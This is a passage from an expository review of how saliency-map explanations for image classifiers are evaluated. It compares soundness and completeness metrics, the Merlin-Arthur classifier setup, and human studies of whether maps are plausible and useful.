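Gupta and colleagues borrowed two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove any false one. Here the statement is that the network assigns label $a$ to image $x$, and the saliency map for that label is the proof. Networks output probabilities, so the class probability $f(x,a)$ measures how true the statement is.

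The strength of the proof is the insertion score with gray infill, which Gupta and colleagues call the AUC metric:

$$g(x,a,m)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s=1}^{d}f\left(x^{(s)},a\right)$$

The image has $d$ pixels, and $x^{(s)}$ is the version that keeps the $s$ pixels ranked highest by the map $m$ and turns the rest gray. The score should be close to the probability on the full image, which gives one condition for scores that are too low and another for scores that are too high:

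$$\alpha=\min\left\{\frac{\max\{g,\epsilon_1\}}{f},\,1\right\},\qquad \beta=\min\left\{\frac{\max\{f,\epsilon_2\}}{g},\,1\right\}$$

Completeness is $\alpha$ and soundness is $\beta$, and the best value of each is 1. The thresholds, 0.01 for $\epsilon_1$ and 0.001 for $\epsilon_2$ in the main experiments, stop tiny probabilities from dominating the result. A label with a probability below 0.01 on the full image automatically gets full completeness, and one whose AUC stays below 0.001 gets full soundness. The method must supply a map for every label. The overall scores are the lowest $\alpha$ and the lowest $\beta$ over all labels for each image, averaged over the images.

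The four-pixel classifier from the start shows how a method can be complete without being sound. Suppose it ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 for the original class and simply reverses the order for the rival class. Ignoring the thresholds, the scores are:

| Label | Order of pixels | Probability, full image | AUC | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original class | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.881 | 0.917 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
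| Rival class | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.119 | 0.520 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The method has perfect completeness, but its worst-case soundness is 0.23 because it makes an unlikely label look likely. With only pixel 4 visible, the rival class has a probability of 0.731.

### Masks that justify a wrong label

Real networks behave in the same way. Gupta and colleagues took two CIFAR-10 photographs, one of a ship and one of a bird, that their network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.99. The network gave a probability of at most 0.00001 to "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird. They then searched for masks that would support these wrong labels. The cat mask reached an AUC of about 0.18, compared with 0.94 for the ship mask, and the frog mask reached 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the bird mask. Smoothing the masks with a total-variation penalty did not prevent this.

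The soundness score for the frog mask depends heavily on the threshold. It is about 0.0014 with $\epsilon_2=0.001$, but 0.14 with $\epsilon_2=0.1$, which the paper uses in some other experiments. Scores computed with different thresholds therefore can't be compared directly.

A larger CIFAR-10 test suggests that the frog was not an unusual case. It used $\epsilon_2=0.1$, checked all ten labels, and measured the AUC only over the range where 20 to 60 per cent of the pixels were visible.

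| Weight of the total-variation penalty | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case completeness | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Worst-case soundness | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Since the AUC can't exceed 1, soundness can't fall below 0.1 with this threshold. The first three results are almost at that minimum, so for nearly every photograph the search found a mask that made the network close to certain of some wrong label. Even the strongest penalty helped only a little. This is the paper's best evidence that a mask's success with the right label can't, by itself, establish what the network relied on.

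The photographs also give some reason to consider how a mask looks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that artifacts were more common or more severe in masks for wrong labels than in masks for right ones. This evidence is weak because they judged it by eye from example images. If the pattern holds generally, though, artifacts in a mask are some evidence that the search is causing the network to give that label. An evaluator who uses only the network's probabilities would miss this evidence.

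An ImageNet photograph shows how soundness can reverse a ranking. The network gave it a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". The table compares two of Gupta and colleagues' masks with one from Phang and colleagues' method, which trains a separate network to draw masks.

| Mask | AUC, desk | AUC, desktop computer | Lowest completeness | Lowest soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
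| Stronger smoothing (penalty 0.01) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Lighter smoothing (penalty 0.001) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The lightly smoothed mask has the highest completeness. However, its AUC for the second label is 0.29, more than twice the probability of 0.13 on the full photograph, so its soundness is about 0.44 (0.13/0.29). The more strongly smoothed mask has only slightly lower completeness and avoids most of this exaggeration. The third mask is perfectly sound, mainly because it gives weak support to both labels.

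### Another photograph as infill

The masks in these examples come from a search that Gupta and colleagues designed to work for any label. With a random photograph $\bar{x}$ from the training set as infill, the search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[-\log f(\tilde{x},a)\right]+\lambda_{TV}\,TV(M)+\lambda_1\lVert M\rVert_1,\qquad \tilde{x}=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot\bar{x}$$

The first term is small when the network assigns a high probability to label $a$, the second penalises ragged masks, and the third penalises large ones. The search takes 2,000 steps and tries ten new photographs at each. By default it works on a coarse grid of 56 by 56 values and enlarges the result by a factor of four. The kept pixels have to outweigh whatever the other photograph shows, and no mask can rely on a particular background because the background keeps changing.

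The main comparison used 1,000 photographs from Imagenette and a ResNet50. All the scores used gray infill, whatever the search had used.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default search | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| No enlargement from a coarse grid | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Weaker total-variation penalty (0.001) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
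| Gray infill during the search | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Blob in the centre of the image | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Working on the full-size grid or weakening the penalty slightly improved insertion, deletion and completeness, but soundness fell sharply. Someone who used only the older scores would choose the less smooth masks. Soundness was the only measure that gave a strong reason for smoothing, and it is the basis of the paper's intrinsic case for smoothing. The marks that smoothing removes raise the probability of the right label a little, but a search that is allowed to draw them can also use them to raise the probability of wrong labels.

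Smoothing sometimes lowers completeness more than this. On the full ImageNet collection, with a ResNet18 and only the top two labels, the penalty and the coarse grid together raised soundness from 0.19 to 0.75 but lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.71. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes, the strongest penalty raised soundness from 0.28 to 0.75 and lowered completeness from 0.80 to 0.55. The definitions don't determine how much completeness is worth giving up, and part of the loss could come from scattered evidence that a smooth mask misses.

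Smooth maps aren't necessarily sound either. Fong and Vedaldi's smooth masks and the speckled maps from gradient times input had almost the same completeness, but the speckled maps scored 0.80 on soundness and the smooth masks only 0.60. The comparison is a little unfair because Gupta and colleagues used a popular reimplementation that differs slightly from Fong and Vedaldi's paper. Still, it suggests that low soundness comes more from searching for a mask that supports a given label than from speckle itself.

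Surprisingly, a search with gray infill did worse in a test that also uses gray. Gupta and colleagues attribute the better completeness of their default masks to having to overcome another photograph, which is harder. On a gray background, a few pixels may be enough, so the search leaves the order of the remaining pixels unsettled, but the AUC depends on the order at every size.

A blob in the centre of the image gets a strong insertion score mostly because photographers tend to centre their subjects. When the researchers cut a random corner out of each photograph and enlarged it, the blob's completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.50, and their own masks' completeness fell from 0.84 to 0.76. They also traced odd horizontal lines in the masks to the way the software orders pixels that all have a mask value of 1. The band that Carter and colleagues had found along the bottom of their images had much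 the same cause.

### Why fewer permitted masks means fewer false proofs

Gupta and colleagues supported the experiments with a theorem about a linear classifier. The classifier sums the contributions $w_ix_i$ and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. A mask certifies a class if the contributions it keeps have a sum with the same sign as the class.

Suppose six coordinates contribute +2, −1, +2, −1, +2 and −1. These add up to 3, so the classifier answers +1. If the mask can contain any coordinates, it can keep only the second, fourth and sixth, which add up to −3 and certify the wrong class. If the mask must be two neighbouring coordinates, it always contains one +2 and one −1, which add up to 1, so every permitted mask certifies the right class.

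This example depends on the order of the numbers. In 16 of their 20 possible orders, two −1s stand side by side, and an interval of two can certify the wrong class. Only intervals of at least five coordinates are safe in every order. The theorem deals with this by shuffling the coordinates at random and allowing longer intervals. It assumes that $x$ and $w$ both have length 1, that no single coordinate is very large, and that the total supports the right class by at least a margin $\gamma$. Then, up to constant factors and with probability $1-\delta$ in each case:

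- some interval of length $\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ certifies the right class;
- no interval of length $\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{d}{\delta}$ certifies the wrong class.

After the shuffle, the contributions in an interval of length $L$ are like $L$ random draws from the whole set, whose average has the right sign. The chance that their sum has the wrong sign shrinks exponentially as $\gamma^2L$ grows. Multiplying that chance by the number of intervals bounds the chance that any interval gives a false proof, and this adds the extra factor of $d$ inside the logarithm. With 10,000 coordinates, there are 9,901 intervals of length 100, but more than $10^{241}$ ways to choose 100 coordinates freely, so some of those choices will almost always support the wrong class.

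The theorem supports limiting the set of masks more than it supports making them smooth. Once the coordinates are shuffled, an interval corresponds to a scattered set in the original order, so a fixed list of random speckle patterns would work as well as a list of compact patches. Evidence for another class in a photograph also often comes in one piece, such as a second animal, which a compact mask can easily select. Gupta and colleagues say that the restriction should ideally suit the task. For photographs, the argument for smooth masks therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

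### What a high score leaves open

Soundness means little without completeness, so comparing methods requires both scores. A random map scored 0.69 for soundness on Imagenette, higher than several serious methods, because it isn't constructed to support any wrong label. Its completeness was only 0.38.

A method can also raise its soundness by using one map for every label. Phang and colleagues' method makes a mask for the network's top label and returns it for all the others too. Gupta and colleagues called this "cheating", though they noted it can be unintentional. When they did the same with their own masks, soundness rose considerably and completeness didn't fall. The threshold helps explain this, since a label with a probability below 0.01 needs no supporting mask, and a confident network often has only one label above that. In the four-pixel example, where both labels are above the threshold,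 using the order 1, 2, 3, 4 for both would raise soundness from 0.23 to 0.96 but lower completeness from 1 to 0.70.

To detect the trick, they propose checking the lowest completeness among the non-top labels with a probability of at least 0.01. Phang and colleagues' method scored badly on this. For photographs with both an elephant and a zebra, it gave both labels the same mask, which contained both animals, while Gupta and colleagues' search found a separate mask for each label.

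The trick shows that soundness in this sense depends on how the method behaves across labels. The soundness score rises because of what the method returns for other labels, while the map for the top label stays exactly the same. Someone who has only that map therefore can't judge its reliability from the method's score.

Whether one map for all labels is cheating at all depends on what the map is for. Jethani and colleagues recommend making a single map on purpose, to avoid exaggerating any one class. With $F(y\mid x)$ for the probabilities of the labels given the full input, and $x_n$ for the part of it that the map ranks in the top $n$ per cent, they look for the map that minimises

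$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,n}\left[D_{KL}\left(F(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,F(y\mid x_n)\right)\right]$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. A map that minimizes the divergence between the original and masked probabilities provably gives the best average result in a test like insertion, provided the method can't see the true label. For the desk photograph, the map would have to keep "desk" near 0.67 and "desktop computer" near 0.13, using the same pixels for both. Both proposals require the masked probabilities to stay close to the original ones, but Gupta and colleagues want a separate proof for each label.

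Their demand can penalise a good mask when a photograph contains two objects. Suppose a network looks at a picture of an elephant and a zebra and assigns a probability of 95 per cent to "elephant" and 5 per cent to "zebra". A mask that shows only the zebra might reach an AUC of 0.8 for "zebra", but its soundness would be about 0.06, as low as if meaningless marks had produced the answer. Yet the mask shows a real zebra that the network can recognise. The softmax formula makes labels compete for probability, so a low probability needn't mean a lack of evidence. Gupta and colleagues found masks for such second labels informative, and they left it to future work to define soundness for images with several correct labels.

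The problems of gray infill also affect the scores. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) warn in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that tests based on masking can easily introduce a bias, since most methods can't completely ignore an input. But the effect of smoothing doesn't seem to depend on gray infill. When Gupta and colleagues scored the CIFAR-100 masks with random photographs as infill, the strongest penalty raised soundness from 0.35 to 0.78 and lowered completeness from 0.67 to 0.54, much as it had with gray.

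The most serious limitation for the dispute about artifacts is that the scores can't be used to tell whether the network used one odd-looking pixel. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If a map ranks first a pixel that the network ignores, the AUC changes by at most 1/50,176, or about 0.00002. Even a thousand ignored pixels at the top could change it by only 0.02. A map could therefore contain a meaningless bright speck, or leave out a pixel that matters a little, without a noticeable change in either score. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't enforce the rule that an input the network doesn't depend on should get a value of zero in the map, and they give this as a reason not to use completeness and soundness alone.

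As with minimal pixel sets, a good result doesn't mean there is only one explanation. Gupta and colleagues also searched for two or four masks for the same photograph that would each support the right label and overlap as little as possible.

They also warn that completeness and soundness don't measure whether people can understand a map, and don't replace other tests, such as checking that the map changes when someone randomises the network's weights. Testing every label also takes a lot of computation, so the main comparison used ten classes; checking only the most probable labels would take less. They worry most that somebody will present good scores as proof that a method is safe in high-risk applications, and they want developers to treat the scores as a sanity check.

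### An opponent who looks for false proofs

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) also use the terms "completeness" and "soundness", but for a different arrangement. They train a classifier, Arthur, to classify images from small parts of them. A program called Merlin picks parts meant to lead Arthur to the right class, and another called Morgana picks parts meant to lead it to a wrong one. Arthur gets no information about which program chose the part, and it may answer "Don't know!".

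In this setting, completeness is the probability that Arthur answers correctly when Merlin chooses the mask, and soundness is the probability that Morgana can't make Arthur name a wrong class. Morgana searches for masks that support wrong labels, so Merlin gains nothing by not searching for them himself, and the loophole of using one mask for all labels is closed.

Morgana prevents label leakage. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in photographs of boats and of islands. Merlin could always show a piece of sea for a boat and a piece of sky for an island, and Arthur could learn this code. Morgana defeats it by showing the sky from a boat picture, which makes Arthur say "island". Arthur then learns to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show parts that distinguish the classes.

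Wäldchen and colleagues turned this into a guarantee about precision, the probability that another image containing the part Merlin shows belongs to the same class. Let Arthur fail on Merlin's parts at most a fraction $\epsilon_c$ of the time in either class, and let Morgana fool him at most a fraction $\epsilon_s$ of the time. Then

$$\text{precision}\ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/r}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(rB)}$$

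The number $r$ is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on images where she could use one of his parts, $B$ is the ratio of the class sizes, and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly related features are spread across the two classes in the data. With $\epsilon_c=0.05$, $\epsilon_s=0.01$, an equally capable Morgana and classes of equal size, the guaranteed precision is 0.94 for $\kappa=1$, 0.85 for $\kappa=10$ and 0.44 for $\kappa=100$, which is worse than the 0.5 from guessing between two equal classes.

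An example with fish and fruit shows why $\kappa$ matters. One class has six pictures with a different single fruit in each, and one picture with all six fish. The other has six pictures with a different single fish in each, and one picture with all six fruits. Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, and this strategy fails on only 2 of the 14 pictures. Yet each fish or fruit appears in exactly one picture of each class, so its precision is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Wäldchen and colleagues can't yet confirm that a real data set has a small $\kappa$. They conjecture that where $\kappa$ is large, Merlin would struggle to find the features that exploit it.

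They tested the idea on census records with a classifier trained to accept only men. They removed marital status and relationship, which correlate with sex and could have served as proxies for it. Merlin could show one feature per person and was penalised for showing "sex". Without a soundness requirement, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, which hid the bias. When they required soundness of at least 90 per cent, Merlin showed "sex" despite the same penalty. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from showing it, but accuracy fell to 0.45, so the classifier no longer discriminated successfully.

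In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the guarantee was close to the measured precision for larger masks but very loose for small ones. One part that Merlin picked from a 4 also occurred in 13 images in the collection, all of them 4s. This kind of check works for small, simple pictures, where exact matches are common enough to count.

The guarantee requires a specially trained classifier, so it can't be used to explain a network that already exists. One could run a Morgana against an ordinary network, but Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that it would nearly always win. A poor score would then be due to the network, since no method of drawing maps could stop Morgana from finding masks that fool it.

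### A definition closer to the single pixel

*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines soundness and completeness in a third way, which is closer to the question of whether a highlighted pixel matters. Soundness is the share of the map's total score that falls on pixels holding information the network uses. Completeness is the share of that information held by pixels with a score above zero.

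Suppose a network takes three units of information from pixel 1 and one unit from pixel 2, and a map scores pixel 1 at 4 and pixel 3 at 1. Soundness is 4/5, because one fifth of the score falls on a pixel the network doesn't use. Completeness is 3/4, because the map misses pixel 2. A meaningless speck would lower soundness, and a brighter speck would lower it more.

| Definition | Completeness | Soundness |
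|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | A label the network finds probable stays probable on the masked image | A label the network finds improbable stays improbable on the masked image |
| Wäldchen and colleagues | The classifier names the true class from the helper's selection | The opponent's selection can't make the classifier name a wrong class |
| Li and colleagues | The map covers the information that the network uses | The map's score falls on pixels that the network uses |

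The same map can satisfy one definition but not another. If a network is 90 per cent sure that a husky is a wolf, a map must support "wolf" to be complete in Gupta and colleagues' sense, but Wäldchen and colleagues would count that answer as a failure.

Nobody knows $I$ for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate it from accuracy. To measure soundness, they start from images with all pixels removed and add pixels back in batches, highest score first. If a batch barely improves accuracy across the data set, they count its pixels as unused. To measure completeness, they remove all pixels that score above a threshold and record how far accuracy falls. Like Rong and colleagues, they fill the gaps with averages of neighbouring pixels.

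These measures respond to the size of the scores as well as their order. One map might give three pixels the scores 1, 2 and 3, and another 1, 1.1 and 100. A deletion test removes the pixels in the same order for both maps, so it gives them identical results, although only the second map scores the third pixel as far more important than the others. The AUC in Gupta and colleagues' definitions also ignores the size of the scores. Li and colleagues altered Grad-CAM maps in two ways that changed the scores a lot and the order very little. Deletion and ROAD, Rong and colleagues' test, gave almost the same curves for both versions, while the new measures distinguished them.

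The estimate still can't show whether the network uses a particular speck. For the network that outputs "panda" when given either a face or bamboo, the procedure could count the bamboo as unused only because it added the face first. Li and colleagues concede that some features may contribute more in combination with others, and they add pixels in batches partly to reduce this bias. Their results also describe batches of pixels over a whole data set, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for checking one mark on one map.

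### Later work on maps for different labels

*CASE* (2025) found that Grad-CAM and similar methods often give nearly identical maps for different labels on the same image, even for the network's top two predictions. These methods show the one-mask loophole even though nobody designed them to exploit it. *CASE* tests for it by measuring how much the highest-ranked areas for two labels overlap. The results need careful interpretation, because a network may use the same part of a photograph for two related labels, and a faithful method would then highlight that part for both.

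*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the Merlin-Arthur arrangement by letting the players exchange encodings of concepts instead of pixels. Its guarantee still depends on $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is large, the helper can use features that appear equally often in both classes and still get high completeness and soundness, as in the fish and fruit example.

Schwenke and Atzmueller avoided infill by using artificial data built from logical rules, so they knew which inputs each answer needed, and by adding an evaluation that can leave an input out altogether. In their earlier tests, every saliency method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in some situations.

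People may disagree over labels partly because they treat different questions as one. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separate "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". If a dog's face supports both breeds equally, it could answer the first question well but the second poorly. They also separate questions about a breed from questions about a broader group, such as "Why dog?", and propose four measures of faithfulness to cover these cases. They argue that the user's purpose should decide which measure applies, though the measures all still test the network's behaviour.

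## The view that an explanation must make sense to people

Gupta and colleagues left human judgement out of their tests because they wanted to measure only what a network responds to. The obvious objection is that people make saliency maps to look at them. If a radiologist can't tell from a map whether a network responded to a tumour or to the edge of the film, the map has explained nothing to her, however accurate its pixel values are. A printout of the network's weights would be useless to her for the same reason, even though it would be perfectly faithful to the network.

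This is a strong argument for maps that people can read, but the case for plausible maps needs a further argument. A map is readable if a person can tell what it highlights, and plausible if the highlights also look like good reasons for the answer. A map can be readable without being plausible. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a map that was brightest over a line of text in a horse photograph. Anyone could see what it highlighted, but the text looked like a bad reason to answer "horse".

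### Human gaze as a standard

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue in *There is More to Attention* that plausibility is as important as faithfulness, and that a map that isn't strictly faithful may still give its users valuable insights.

Ayyar and colleagues work with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and calculate at each layer how much every patch should draw on every other. Maps made from these attention values tend to be noisy. Ayyar and colleagues combine the values across layers and keep only those at least $K$ standard deviations above the average. If five patches had the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the average and the standard deviation would both be 2. With $K=1$, the threshold would be 4 and only the last patch would remain. The filter is based on the assumption that rare, strong values carry the information. Like the threshold in Rectified Gradient,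 it can produce a tidy map by discarding many weak pieces of evidence.

The study measured plausibility by comparing the maps with eye-tracking records of people looking for the architectural style in 284 photographs of buildings in Mexico. The table gives the average correlation with gaze and the insertion and deletion scores. RFEM is the new method, and RFEM-Class is a version that makes a map for a chosen class.

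| Method | Correlation with gaze | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM-Class | 0.489 | 0.878 | 0.282 |
| SAW | 0.458 | 0.861 | 0.296 |
| RFEM | 0.450 | 0.867 | 0.323 |
| Gradient × relevance | 0.447 | 0.867 | 0.325 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.552 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 0.410 | 0.848 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.820 | 0.414 |

Ranking the methods by gaze gives almost the same order as ranking them by deletion, so plausibility and faithfulness don't have to conflict. But the rankings may agree because a network that recognises building styles well uses many of the features people use.

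Plain RFEM ignores the network's output layer, so it gives the same map for every class. It still matched gaze better than three of the five class-specific methods. A map can evidently look sensible by marking the interesting parts of a photograph, without any information about why the network chose one answer over another.

### A score that allows for clutter

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, designed an automatic score that takes the reader into account. Much like an insertion test, theirs starts with a blurred photograph and sharpens the areas that a map ranks highest. They plot the network's performance against the amount of information in the picture rather than the number of sharpened pixels. They estimate that information from the size of the compressed image file relative to the original.

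Their first reason was that counting pixels penalises maps with connected regions, because a grainy map can spread the same number of pixels over much more of the image. They found this perverse, since clutter makes a picture harder for people to take in. Their second reason was that some pixels are more informative than others. People can easily recognise a cat from a sketch, but not from a small patch of its fur with the same number of pixels.

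Only the clutter argument depends on human readers. The argument about sketches is reasonable for any test of this kind, because scattered pixels can also reveal the outline of a whole object to a network. If a compact patch took up 5 per cent of the file size and the same number of scattered pixels took up 15 per cent, the new score would compare the scattered pixels with a compact area about three times as large.

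Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed XRAI, which divides the photograph into overlapping regions along its visible edges, adds up the integrated-gradients scores in each region, and ranks the regions by their score per unit of area. One measure is the probability of the original class as a share of its value on the full photograph. On that measure, grouping raised the area under the curve from 0.575 to 0.749 on a ResNet50 and from 0.601 to 0.720 on an Inception network. Grad-CAM, whose maps are also smooth, scored 0.760 and 0.703.

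Adding up pixel scores over a region may make a saliency map more accurate, as well as neater for readers, because single-pixel scores can be erratic. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed functions of two pixels that peak sharply where both pixels equal 127, so that changing either one causes a steep drop. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of the two pixels a score of zero, but the total for the pair was reliable.

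The higher scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the test was designed not to penalise connected regions. Kapishnikov and colleagues also supported the test by noting that its rankings agreed with visual inspection of the maps and with measures of how well they located objects. This agreement won't reassure anyone who doubts that good-looking maps are faithful. XRAI's neat outlines also come from the edges in the photograph, and only the ranking of the regions depends on the network.

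### Convincing but wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to treat plausibility as faithfulness. Their example is a system that learns from reasons written by people, then writes a reason for each of a model's answers. This training rewards the system for sounding like a person but doesn't guarantee that its reasons match how the model reached its answers. A confusing map at least gives its user a reason to be careful, but an explanation that is plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case, they argue, because its accuracy can have legal consequences.

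*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. It points out that people explain things for several purposes, including to improve someone's understanding, to check that the explainer understands, to assign blame and to persuade. On this account, being convincing is an aim of the explainer. A developer who chooses whichever of ten maps users find most convincing is selecting for persuasion, and the users may understand the network no better.

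The same problem affects researchers who judge maps by eye. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias when someone sees a map that highlights the object, concludes that the network used the object, and so accepts the map as correct. The paper still describes human evaluation as useful for debugging. This seems right, because a surprising highlight can suggest something to test, as the text in the horse photograph did.

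None of this refutes the case for readability. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using plausibility as evidence of faithfulness, and one could accept their argument and still want a faithful map to be easy to read. Experiments are needed to determine whether tidier maps help people.

### Liking, trusting and predicting

A person may like a map, trust it, or predict the network's behaviour better using it, and any of these can happen without the others. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) measured all three. The study divided 166 graduates in information and communication technology into groups that saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. Grad-CAM produces broad coloured patches, Guided Backpropagation produces mostly fine edges, and LIME shows separate sections of the photograph.

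Each person worked through 12 ImageNet classes. For each class they saw three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of the class the network would get right, and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
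| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The differences in satisfaction and trust were not statistically significant. The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy better than both other groups and made fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. Yet Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic measures. People were fairly satisfied with the maps, even though they were wrong about single photographs more than a third of the time. Guessing would have made them wrong half the time.

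Only Grad-CAM's maps lay over a clearly visible copy of the photograph, which could have made them easier to use and may explain more of the method's advantage than its smooth patches do. However, Kares and colleagues also displayed the original above every map. They had no group without maps, so the experiment can't show that any of the three methods helped.

The automatic scores were poor predictors of how well people estimated accuracy. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates for LIME. Maps that concentrated their score on fewer pixels were associated with better estimates in the Guided Backpropagation group and worse ones in the Grad-CAM group. Some of these associations may be accidental, because the study used only 12 classes and the analysis accounted for differences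 between participants but not for other differences between the classes.

### Reading a map when the answer is known

In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, a person might read the network's maps correctly and still fail to predict what it would do. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked the simpler question of whether people can tell from a map which of two things mattered more to a network.

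They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each. In one version of the collection the caption always named the right class, and in others some or all of the captions could be replaced by random words. They trained a network on each version and then tested it on photographs without captions. If a network stayed accurate, they inferred that it had relied mainly on the picture.

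Fifty people recruited online then looked at integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps from two of the networks, one trained with reliable captions and the other with the noisiest. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type, and in each task saw four photographs with their maps. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, on scales of 1 to 10, and how confident they were.

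People using the maps correctly picked the more important of the two only 52 per cent of the time, when chance was 50 per cent. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. For the cab network trained with reliable captions, they thought the caption mattered more, though the network did well without it. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

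This experiment measured whether people understood the maps, and they almost completely failed to. It can't show whether the maps were unfaithful or people misread them, because both would produce the same ratings. The "right" answer is also only approximate, since a network that stays accurate without captions may still use them when they are there. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues didn't test smoother maps such as Grad-CAM's, so the result can't show whether tidying the maps would have helped.

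Julien Colin and colleagues got more encouraging results in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), which tested whether maps help people predict a classifier's decisions. Müller (2024) reports in a systematic review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, that saliency maps helped people detect a biased classifier and learn how a network told two similar kinds of leaf apart. The maps didn't help people predict which of two similar fox species a network would choose when the network often confused the two. The fox maps probably looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong.

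Colin and colleagues also used substitute maps that mark eye-catching parts of a photograph without any reference to a network. People predicted the network's behavior worse with these than with no map, which is good evidence that the real maps contained useful information about the network. But Kares and colleagues report that measures of faithfulness didn't predict which maps would be most useful.

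### Recognising the highlighted pixels

Another way to test a map is to hide everything except its highest-ranked pixels and ask people what they see. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues did this with 60 photographs, keeping 5 per cent of each. The visible part came from Grad-CAM, from XRAI, or from the eye movements or drawings of 25 people who had marked what mattered. Twenty-four participants read a label such as "desert" and decided whether the next fragment matched it. In a second experiment, another 24 people did a harder version, where every wrong label named a similar scene, such as "wheat field" for a desert. Finally, 32 of the participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each fragment depicted its class.

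| Photographs | Measure | Human gaze | Human drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Errors, harder version | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Objects | Rating | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | Errors, harder version | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Indoor scenes | Rating | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | Errors, harder version | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
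| Landscapes | Rating | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

A cleanly outlined region is little use to a person if it contains the wrong thing. XRAI and Grad-CAM both produce connected regions, but XRAI did better than Grad-CAM on lighthouses and windmills and much worse on offices and dining rooms. Müller and colleagues noticed that XRAI preferred areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, windows and dark computer screens, which could belong to many rooms. Grad-CAM more often included the dishes on a dining table.

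The ratings followed the errors closely, so people were good judges of which fragments they could recognise. But the rating question was about the photograph and its label, so the ratings don't show that people can judge whether a map is faithful. When Müller and colleagues gave the same fragments to the network, its results broadly matched people's on where Grad-CAM and XRAI did well. The results differed for the fragments that people had chosen, so what is informative to a person may not be informative to a network.

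Müller and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Lu and colleagues, which is the most direct evidence that tidiness helps. People classified fragments more accurately when the method produced connected areas rather than scattered pixels, and measures of faithfulness did not match these results. But recognising an object in the kept pixels is not the same as understanding the network. A person's failure to recognise scattered dots doesn't show whether the network used them, and Carter and colleagues' networks classified such dots almost perfectly.

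### When maps help and when they mislead

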